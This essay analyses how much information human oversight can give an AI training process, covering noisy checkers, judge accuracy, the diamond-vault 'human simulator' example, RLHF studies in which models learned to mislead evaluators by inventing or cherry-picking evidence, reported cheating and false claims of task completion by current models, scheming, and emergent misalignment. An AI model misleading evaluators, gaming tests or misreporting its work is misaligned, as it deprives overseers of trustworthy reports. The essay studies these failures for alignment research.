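$$I(Y^*; S_H, S_A) = I(Y^*; S_H) + I(Y^*; S_A \mid S_H)$$

The last term measures only the information that the additional signal adds to the human one. If reviewers prefer programs with tidy comments, a second AI judge trained on their choices will probably share that preference and add little. Running the programs shows which ones work, regardless of how they look. When the test results fully determine the right answer, the error floor disappears.

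An independent check can be useful even if it is often wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training on a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails correct ones. What matters in its model is the difference

$$J = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If $J$ is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong answers. If it is zero, the rewards favor neither correct nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same boundary at zero. As long as correct answers pass the checker more often than wrong ones, random checker errors therefore slow learning but don't change its final result.

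Errors in feedback can lower performance surprisingly little. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the checker made each kind of error 5 per cent of the time, and 0.869 when it made each 30 per cent of the time. If half of the model's answers are correct, a verdict carries 0.71 bits of information about whether an answer is correct in the first case and 0.12 in the second. At 50 per cent, when verdicts carry no information, the best score was still 0.781, presumably because of what the model could already do, a separate penalty for bad formatting, and the practice of taking the highest score from each run. The runs shared one random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

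Those experiments added errors at random, but real checkers' errors often follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. If the tests never include empty input, a program that crashes on empty input will pass every time, and training will not discourage the bug. The person who wrote the tests may also overlook empty input when reviewing the code, so the tests and the review can both miss the same bug.

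Some systematic errors are less harmful. A mathematics checker that expects "0.5" and rejects "1/2" mainly teaches the model to write decimals, although it also wastes correct solutions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject many valid answers in this way, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones. One remedy it tests keeps the rule-based checker and uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers.

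The remedy works best where something other than human opinion determines the correct answer, as in arithmetic, working code and many predictions. It can also help with questions that depend only partly on opinion. For example, two people who disagree about a medical treatment may agree once a trial shows which patients recover. But no external test can show whether a person prefers honesty or tact. That is a fact about the person, so evidence about it has to come from what people say and do.

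## Judging work beyond the judge's competence

People can judge an answer only by what they understand of it. As AI systems take on harder work, overseers' verdicts become less accurate, and the information in those verdicts falls much faster than their accuracy.

Suppose a judge has to say whether a piece of work is right or wrong. Both are equally likely beforehand, and the judge is correct with probability $p$ in either case. The verdict then conveys $1 - H_2(p)$ bits about whether the work is right.

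| Accuracy of one judge | Bits per verdict | Independent judges needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.029 | about 65 |
| 51% | 0.0003 | about 6,800 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Close to chance, the information depends on the square of the judge's lead over a coin flip:

$$1 - H_2(p) \approx \frac{2}{\ln 2}\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

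The number of verdicts needed therefore grows in proportion to $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$. If the judge's lead over chance falls from ten percentage points to one, about 100 times as many verdicts are needed. At four minutes each, the 6,800 verdicts needed to settle a single yes/no question would take about 450 hours.

### What repetition can repair

Suppose readers must judge which of two English translations of a Hungarian novel is more faithful. Those who know a little Hungarian might be right only 60 per cent of the time, but a majority vote among 65 of them will usually be right if their mistakes are independent.

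Readers who don't know Hungarian can only guess, and even a million guesses contain no information about faithfulness. If unfaithful translations tend to read more smoothly, these readers will be wrong more often than right. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 65 of them will be wrong about 95 per cent of the time. A system trained on their choices will become less faithful.

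*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people assess language models' answers, found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, surface features that can hide factual errors.

A misleading signal still contains information. The formula gives the same 0.029 bits at 40 per cent accuracy as at 60, because a learner that knew the readers were usually wrong could reverse their choices. To find out that they were usually wrong, the learner would need some pairs of translations that a bilingual expert had already judged. It would also need to know which passages mislead readers, because reversing the choices on easy passages would turn correct labels into wrong ones.

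A weak signal helps only a learner that averages over many labels. Developers rarely collect 65 verdicts on one item, so the learner has to combine verdicts on similar items, but a neural network may instead memorise each label, including the mistakes. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, trained networks on data with 40 per cent label noise. Accuracy rose faster on the training labels than on new cases, and the gap kept growing. It persisted under standard remedies such as label smoothing.

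### Judges who share errors

The figure of 65 judges assumes that their mistakes are independent. If any two judges' verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ verdicts is as variable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 judges are worth about 10 independent judges, and a million are worth no more than that. Even at a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 judges are worth only 91.

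The formula describes how much the average varies but doesn't determine how often a majority is right. In the first two rows below, each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, and the correlation between two judges being right on the same question is 0.1.

| How accuracy varies between questions | Majority of 1,000 judges is right |
|---|---|
| 64% on fifteen questions in sixteen, 0% on the other | 94% |
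| 75.5% on half of the questions, 44.5% on the other half | 50% |
| 60% on every question (independent errors) | almost 100% |

In the middle row, the vote does worse than one judge chosen at random. On half of the questions, most judges lean slightly towards the wrong answer, and voting turns that lean into a near-certain error. To predict whether a panel will help, an organisation therefore needs to know how often most of its members are wrong, which it can't learn from how much they agree.

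Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem if the judges have similar training. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used Claude 5.5 models to classify reviews that other Claude 5.5 models had written. The paper says agreement between its two model coders shows "consistency, not accuracy", because no person checked their work.

### A truthful reporter or a simulator of the overseer

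Suppose instead that overseers make no mistakes on the cases they can check and leave the rest unlabelled. Training can still go wrong, because the labels don't determine what the system will do in the unlabelled cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor can forecast the resulting picture correctly only if its internal computation somehow reflects the swap or the tampering. The proposal is to train a second part, the reporter, to use that computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still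 on the pedestal?"

People can provide reliable answers only for scenarios they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would match all of those answers, so using them as training labels provides zero bits of information about which kind training has produced. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's account of events into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. If the system tampers with the camera in a way nobody can detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

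Unlike a model that recognises tests, a human simulator follows the same rule everywhere. Its answers become false only when the system's plans become too complicated for people to follow.

Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 scenarios in predictable ways, the simulator can reproduce all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches 9,900.

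Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Translation might be easier to learn, since the predictor already represents what is happening. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from people's, imitating a person could be easier.

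Attempts to make training favor truthful reporters over human simulators run into further counterexamples. A human simulator's answer depends only on what people can see, so one idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, points out that a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful.

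*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is more optimistic, partly because models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. It proposes training a model on a range of oversight quality, from poor to good, and then asking it at deployment to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. However, all the training examples come from real evaluators, so a model that learned what the best of them would believe could fit the examples as well as one that learned what is true.

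### Modelling what the judge believes

A mistaken judgement can still be good evidence of what someone values if the person's beliefs are known. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and evaluators watching a video approved because they thought it had grasped it. A learning algorithm that accounted for this belief could infer that people value grasping the ball, and would not reward hovering.

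Lang and Forré assume that a person cares about a list of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security vulnerability, and gives each a weight $R_\omega$. The true value of a piece of behaviour $\xi$ is the weighted sum of the features it has, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$. The person's rating after seeing $o$ is the weighted sum of the features they believe it has, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$:

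$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

The learner knows the features, the beliefs and the ratings, and has to infer the weights. In an example adapted from the paper, the reviewer gives a weight of 2 to validity, 1 to simplicity and −5 to a vulnerability.

| Program | What the reviewer believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A: valid and simple | Valid and simple | 3 |
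| B: valid | Valid | 2 |
| C: valid, with a vulnerability | Valid | 2 |
| D: valid, with a vulnerability | Valid, with a vulnerability | −3 |

Suppose that the learner has seen only A, B and C. If it assumes that the reviewer noticed everything, it will conclude that vulnerabilities don't matter, because B and C have the same rating. If it takes into account that the reviewer missed the vulnerability in C, the ratings contain no information about vulnerabilities, and even a positive weight would fit. Adding program D lets the learner infer the weight of −5 and correct the value of C from 2 to −3, although the reviewer never finds out about the mistake.

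Ambiguity remains if some change in the weights would leave every rating the same but alter the true value of some possible behaviour. It disappears if the beliefs in the data are varied enough that weighted sums of them can reproduce the true features of any possible behaviour. Prior knowledge can also resolve ambiguity. In an example about children's stories, the learner already knows that a child's weights on scariness and on moral lessons are exact opposites, so learning one reveals the other.

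The reviewer therefore doesn't have to spot every vulnerability, but must sometimes believe that one is present. If reviewers never notice a certain kind of flaw, their ratings contain no information about how bad it is. An overseer could instead describe the flaw to them and ask, since people who can't find a vulnerability may still know that they don't want one. The system would then need an honest account of which programs contain the flaw, which the truthful reporter was meant to provide.

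The harder requirement is knowing what people believe. Lang and Forré relax it by allowing a substitute model that can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model can. If the substitute leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right answer, but it always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct model would. A very flexible substitute is therefore more likely to include the truth, but also more likely to leave other answers possible. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

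### Evaluators misled by trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five freelance evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

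For the story questions, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model and one based on general human preferences. A false positive is a wrong output that evaluators approved. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted false positives only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
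| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while correctness barely improved. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write less readable programs that passed simple tests.

An error rate of 58.5 per cent on a choice between two options is worse than guessing. If about half of the model's answers were correct, evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than correct ones. Training the model further on such verdicts would favour wrong answers.

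*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that much of the effect came from flaws in the training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during RLHF. By GPT-4o's assessment, this left too little information to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. In a rerun, the trained model answered about 98 per cent of the questions with the same letter.

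Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full story, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts either.

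The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF as developers normally practise it, but better evidence about what can happen when a reward reflects how convincing an answer is and contains almost no information about whether it is true. Judging work beyond one's competence creates a similar situation. The rerun suggests that the danger depends heavily on how much information the judge has, since the same kind of training improved accuracy once the reward model had access to the story.

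### When checking is easier than producing

Overseers often don't need to be able to do the work themselves, only to check it. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can be beyond any practical method, but a laptop can multiply two proposed factors almost instantly. That check gives the overseer full information about whether the factors are right, even if the system is far more capable than the overseer. If the system finds the right factors in only one attempt in 100, the overseer can reject the failures and will have the answer after 100 attempts on average.

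When correct answers are rare, an answer that passes an imperfect check is less likely to be correct. Suppose a checker passes 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, 95 per cent of those that pass will be correct, but if only one in 100 is correct, the share falls to about 16 per cent. A check that works well on routine tasks may therefore be inadequate for harder ones, where fewer answers are correct.

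Some researchers hope to make checking easier by having people review small summaries of what a program should do. One such summary is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a function's output breaks a stated rule. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers ten functions each and asked whether an AI-written assertion correctly described each one. The programmers correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases.

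If half of the assertions are correct, each verdict conveys about 0.04 bits, and a programmer's approval raises the chance that an assertion is correct only from 50 to 59 per cent. The errors are easy to overlook. In the paper's opening example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion should avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair with equal values, so it would raise an error when the function correctly reported that two identical numbers were close.

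Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. The study selected functions for which an AI model had produced a plausible but wrong assertion, so the figures describe difficult cases, not code review in general.

Spot checks can also miss errors in long proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests AI models on research-level mathematics, reports that a typical faulty proof contains one wrong claim or one added assumption that makes the problem much easier. If one step in 200 is wrong, a referee who checks ten steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they meant. This is similar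 to the task that Kaufman and colleagues gave their programmers.

A judge can also prove that a program is insecure by finding one working attack, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is secure. A clean test record likewise doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### Research that reviewers cannot reliably mark

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that this research could be convincing but wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

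Tasks are crisp if they have clear criteria for success and fuzzy if they don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgement of them is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about a much more capable one. There is no benchmark for this, and deploying the capable model to find out could be dangerous.

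Training on reviewers' approval makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a batch of research contains 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious mistakes and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, and each round of training eliminates whatever they catch.

| Rounds of training | Mistakes per batch | Share that are subtle | Share that reviewers would catch |
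|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 83% |
| 1 | 17 | 47% | 57% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 88% | 29% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 98% | 21% |

The research improves in every round, so the feedback is useful. But over three rounds, the number of mistakes reviewers find falls 75-fold, while the actual number falls only 19-fold. An organisation that relied on its reviewers' counts would greatly overestimate the improvement. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make different mistakes from people, which would lower the reviewers' catch rate further.

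Individually sound papers can also add up to a misleading conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose that the probability of scheming was 50 per cent beforehand and that each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, that it still has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that the papers provide no evidence if it is. The probability of scheming is then about 5 per cent, and another hundred papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

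Human researchers share assumptions too, and science has often recovered from its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, until experiment and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this kind of correction takes repeated attempts, whereas one mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system. The strength of their reply depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems whose failures they can survive.

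Current models sometimes misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They predict that errors will become harder to catch, but the paper doesn't test this.

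One proposed test of oversight uses tasks that experts can mark but non-experts can't. One group would use AI agents to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. Because the organisers would know where the errors were, they could measure how many the reviewers missed. The experiment would measure the effect of the gap between non-experts and experts, which might be a poor guide to the effect of the gap between experts and a system that understands the work better than they do.

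## What a trained model already knows about human values

Before anyone judges its answers, a language model has trained on trillions of words in which people give advice, apologise, quarrel and complain about each other's behaviour. The counts so far mostly start from a learner that knows much less about people. The AI researcher Nora Belrose describes this training data as "dripping with human values and concepts". A commenter on the essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult* rejects as plainly false the assumption that a capable system would find human values hard to model, arguing that language models already understand these values well as people express them in language.

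If these critics are right, the fourth premise of the general argument fails, because judgements need to supply only what the text has left open. Write $T$ for the text. The information that text and judgements provide together is

$$I(V;T,Y) = I(V;T) + I(V;Y \mid T)$$

and the uncertainty that remains before anyone gives a judgement is the conditional entropy

$$H(V \mid T) = H(V) - I(V;T)$$

As with judgements, how much uncertainty remains depends on whose values the designers want. If the text shows that 84 per cent of people take the same side on each of the ten trade-offs in the running example, the majority preference on each is known, but 6.3 bits of uncertainty remain about any one user. If opinion is evenly split on every trade-off, all 10 bits remain.

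Singling out a particular hypothesis $v$ takes $-\log_2 P(v)$ bits, where $P(v)$ is its probability under the prior, and entropy is the average of this quantity over the prior. Suppose there are $2^{40}$ possible value functions (rules for scoring outcomes), and pretraining has divided 99 per cent of the probability equally among eight of them and the rest equally among the others.

| Situation | Bits needed to single out the right value function |
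|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 40 |
| Right one is among the eight favourites | 3.0 |
| Right one is not among them | 46.6 |

If the right value function is among the eight favourites 99 per cent of the time, as the prior assumes, the learner needs about 3.5 bits on average to identify it, less than a tenth of what it would need with no prior. But if the right function is outside the eight half of the time, the average rises to about 25 bits. With a confident prior, a learner needs few bits to identify a favoured hypothesis, but slightly more to identify any other than it would need with no prior.

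At 0.36 bits per judgement, three bits take at least nine judgements. If none of the eight favourites is right, the learner needs well over a hundred judgements to rule them all out and then find the right hypothesis among a trillion. This assumes that somebody asks questions on which the favourites are wrong. If all eight are right on every question that anyone asks, the learner will remain wrongly confident that one of them is correct.

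### Where the bits are paid

In an online discussion of Nayebi's lower bound on the communication needed for agreement, one reader proposed a way around it. Even if human values are large, complicated and fragile, a system could deduce almost all of them from its pretraining data if it had the right pointer, meaning a short message that picks out something the model has already learned. After pretraining, people would only have to supply the pointer. In the example above, the pointer is three bits long.

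A defender of the bound answered that a pointer is an index into a large space of hypotheses, and that building the index during pretraining already requires resolving the same ambiguity. On this view, the bound applies at whatever stage the bits are acquired. The reader agreed, but added that 30 trillion tokens of text hold about $10^{15}$ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

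The defender is right that if a good enough description of people's values takes a million bits, then text and judgements together must provide a million bits. But a limit on oversight depends on the stronger claim that people must provide those bits through judgements, which doesn't follow. People wrote the text for their own reasons, and using it takes none of the overseer's attention.

The figure of $10^{15}$ bits is an upper bound. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of text, which gives $4.8 \times 10^{14}$ bits for 30 trillion tokens. A more realistic total is around $10^{14}$, since English carries about one bit per character and a token is roughly four characters. If one bit in a million of that concerned what people value, the text would still supply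 100 million bits. The earlier estimate for settling a million separate objectives was 27 million bits, ignoring the unknown constant.

According to the same source, reinforcement learning on machine-checkable tasks may require a model to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information, whereas each token in pretraining can carry several bits.

But the size of the text doesn't determine how many of its bits concern values. Much of the text is repetitive, and most of the rest is about other subjects, such as football results and drug interactions. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each can hold about $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ bits, so training has to discard nearly all the information in the text. It keeps information, including information about values, to the extent that it helps to predict text. Information about values probably helps a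 good deal on subjects that people often discuss, and very little in situations that nobody has written about, such as choices that only a much more capable system will face.

### A pointer of 26 bytes

How short can a useful pointer be? Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured this for mathematics. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, froze all of them, and trained a tiny correction to each weight matrix $W$:

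$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions in the model's own weights, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the $v_i$. Because many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, the whole correction can have as few as one parameter. A correction with 13 parameters of 16 bits each takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

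Morris and colleagues trained the model on the 7,500 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, rewarding each attempt whose final answer exactly matched the answer key. For comparison, they also trained corrections of the same size by having the model imitate written solutions.

| Parameters trained | Score after training on rewards | Score after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

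They attribute the difference to what each training method makes the model absorb. A written solution contains many bits, and the model has no way to separate the ones that matter, so it uses its small capacity on phrasing as well as on how to solve the problem. A reward carries at most one bit, but that bit concerns success. This qualifies the comparison of written feedback with scores, since a richer signal is only better for a learner with room to store it or some way to pick out the relevant parts.

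It is unclear how much the 13 parameters improved the model, because the paper gives two different scores for the untrained model. The text gives 76 per cent, which would make the gain 15 points. The main results table gives 88.2 per cent, which would make the gain about three points, and lists 76.0 as the score of a smaller model. The harder tests give better evidence. After training on more difficult problems, the model averaged 50.1 per cent across six tests with 13 parameters trained, compared with 40.3 untrained and 55.2 with all 7.6 billion trained. Training 13 parameters therefore achieved about two thirds of the full improvement, though Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from earlier work.

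A 208-bit correction is too small to contain a course in mathematics, so it must be drawing on abilities the model already had, much as a teacher can improve a good student's exam marks by telling them to show their working. Larger models also needed smaller corrections to come close to their best scores, as one would expect if a model that knows more needs less information to direct it to what it knows.

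A short correction can still take a lot of feedback to find. With four attempts at each problem and three passes through the problems, there were 90,000 verdicts, which could carry up to 90,000 bits. The correction could store at most 208 bits. At 0.36 bits each, 578 human comparisons would carry that many, but they would not be guaranteed to identify the right 208 bits.

The experiment is weak evidence about values for other reasons too. Its answer key had almost no errors, whereas human judges make many, some of them systematic. The model could solve at least three quarters of the problems before training, so it needed only a small change. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar examples during pretraining, and Llama models needed larger corrections at every scale. Most importantly, a method that gives the right answers on one set of word problems will usually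 be right on the next, and anyone can check the answers. With values, two rules can agree on everything in the training data and still differ in a situation that matters. The result shows that a few bits can redirect a trained model when something reliable picks the direction, but it doesn't show how well human judgements would pick it.

### When a few bits point the wrong way

If a small change to a model can bring out good behaviour it has already learned to represent, a small change can also bring out bad behaviour. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, can make it give false medical advice or express support for Hitler, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In many cases, one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this effect.

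A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose pretraining has left a model with three hypotheses about the character it is supposed to play. The helpful character writes bad code 1 per cent of the time, and the other two write it every time.

| Character | Before training | After two pieces of bad code |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful in general | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| Malicious in general | 1% | 90% |
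| Writes bad code but is otherwise helpful | 0.1% | 9% |

Each piece of bad code provides $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of evidence against the helpful character. The malicious and narrow characters predict bad code equally well, so the malicious one stays ten times as likely as the narrow one however much bad code the model sees. It started out more likely because it was more common in the text, where people who do harm on purpose in one area often do it in others.

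Language models don't literally carry out this calculation, and the starting probabilities are invented. But it explains why training can instill other values even when the model's prior makes good values easy to specify with little information. The developers who chose the bad code wanted to change one habit, and the model's prior determined what else changed with it. Adding examples of sound advice on other subjects would distinguish a malicious character from one that only writes bad code, but the developers would have to know that this distinction was needed.

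Because of the same connections between topics, training a model to behave well in many areas may also make it behave well in areas the training didn't cover. Some researchers hope for this "emergent alignment", but it is harder to demonstrate than its opposite, because a model that already behaves well in most ordinary situations has little room to visibly improve.

### How structure reduces the need

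A prior reduces the number of judgements a learner needs by making some hypotheses more probable than others. The learner also needs fewer judgements if the hypotheses share a structure that lets a judgement about one case settle many others. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) works out how much structure a learner needs in one setting.

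In their setting, an existing model proposes several answers to each prompt, and a person marks each answer as good or bad. From these marks the learner has to work out how to pick a good answer from a new batch. It does so by learning to compare answers in pairs and then running a tournament among the candidates. The existing model must be right often enough for the batch to contain a good answer. If each answer is good with probability at least $\gamma$, then

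$$k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

answers are enough to include a good one with probability $1-\epsilon$. At one good answer in five and a tolerance of 1 per cent, this means 24 answers.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite amount of marking can teach the learner to choose if and only if a number called the "alignment dimension" is finite. The definition uses a set of $d$ cases, each made up of a prompt and two answers. There are $2^d$ ways to label one answer in each case good and the other bad. If every one of these labelings fits some reward function that the learner considers possible, then knowing the verdicts on some of the cases never settles the rest. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which such a set exists.

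The ten trade-offs have a dimension of 10, because all 1,024 combinations of answers are possible. Suppose instead that people differ only in how upsetting a truth has to be before they would rather hear something tactful. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, and specifying one exactly could take unlimited bits. But the dimension is 1, because anyone who wants frankness about a serious illness also wants it about a bad haircut, so the answers in two cases can never vary independently. If every situation had its own value, unrelated to the rest, the dimension of an unlimited set of situations would be infinite, and no finite number of judgements would be enough. Whether the bounds of Marklund and colleagues are alarming also depends on whether the dimension is finite or infinite.

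The theorem does not establish which side of the line human values fall on. It assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, that every answer is simply good or bad, and that the marks contain no mistakes. New prompts must come from the same source as the old ones, and the existing model must already produce good answers at a fixed minimum rate, which is hard to guarantee for work beyond the judges' competence.

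There is a more direct case for thinking that human values have a small core. The brain seems to steer behaviour through a limited number of innate signals, such as pain, hunger and the pleasure of company. If everything a person wants passes through that bottleneck, then a few underlying dimensions might explain most of their choices. One estimate of the benefit uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning someone's goals by watching them act. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, the learner needs no more than about

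$$m = \frac{2k}{\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to perform within $\epsilon$ of the person, with a failure probability of $\delta$. In this formula $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a thousand features give about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features give about 120 million, a saving of nearly 200-fold.

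The ratio is more informative than the totals. The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so a thousand-dimensional set of values may need fewer than 21 billion. The figures of ten and a thousand dimensions are also guesses. Fixing each weight to within 1 per cent takes about 6.6 bits, or 66 bits for ten features and 6,600 for a thousand. At 0.36 bits per comparison, 66 bits would take at least 185 comparisons, which a dozen people could make in a morning. One test of whether values have about ten dimensions is whether predictions of a person's choices improve quickly over the first one or two hundred comparisons and only slowly after that.

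However, something with few dimensions can still need a long description. The formula assumes the features are known, and each of them could be very complicated. A language model probably has one direction in its internal activity for elephants, and changing a single number along it can make the model talk more or less about them, but nobody could use that number to explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them. Similarly, a direction that separates good conduct from bad relies on everything else the model has learned about conduct. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter has some workable notion of goodness, so 8 gigabytes is an upper limit on the size of that notion, though a very loose one.

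Simple innate signals do not imply simple values. A child starts with a few drives and then spends twenty years among other people, and much of what the adult cares about comes from those years. A system with the same drives might arrive at similar values if it had similar experiences, but most of the information about those values would then come from the experiences. The low-dimensional argument is therefore best seen as supporting the argument from pretraining, because the text supplies the complicated features and judgements have to supply only the weights.

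### Knowing values and acting on them

Most writers who still expect alignment to be hard now concede that a capable system will know what people value, but they doubt that this knowledge will govern what it does. A swindler, for example, may understand what his victims care about better than their friends do and still cheat them. The essay *A central AI alignment problem* argues that working out how to aim a very capable system at anything is harder than working out where to aim it.

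To predict the next line of a novel during pretraining, a model has to represent cruel characters as well as kind ones, and to predict a fraudulent email, it has to represent what makes a lie convincing. The text therefore contains information about what people value and about many ways to ignore or exploit it. The mutual information $I(V;T)$ measures how much the text reveals about people's values, so it is the same whether a model later serves those values or uses its knowledge to flatter people.

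People who discuss alignment in terms of bits disagree about whether a trained model's knowledge of human values should count. Some define a bit as the power to halve a set of possibilities, so they argue that bits that don't help designers narrow down the set of possible systems aren't really about human values. Others reply that the amount of information only sets an upper limit on what a receiver could achieve. They compare the situation to a perfect telephone line to someone whose language you don't speak, where the line has plenty of capacity and the problem is translation.

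Much of this disagreement disappears once the two sides treat what people value and whether training will produce a system that acts on those values as separate questions. Even if a model has stored all ten of the person's answers, so that $H(V \mid T)$ is zero, more information about those answers won't help designers predict whether the model will follow them. Designers need training that connects the answers to the model's choices, and then a way to audit whether that training worked.

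Judgements can make that connection, but predictable mistakes in them can favour a model that aims at people's approval, just as they favoured the human simulator over the direct translator. Even a strong prior for the intended target may not prevent this. Suppose the prior favours "what this person values" over "what this person would approve of" by 50 to 1, and the learner assigns a 1 per cent chance to a judgement departing from what the person values, but no chance to it departing from what the person would approve of. If the person approves a convincing falsehood once, that judgement is 100 times as likely under the second hypothesis. This single mistake shifts the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of approval, and a large preference dataset contains thousands of mistakes.

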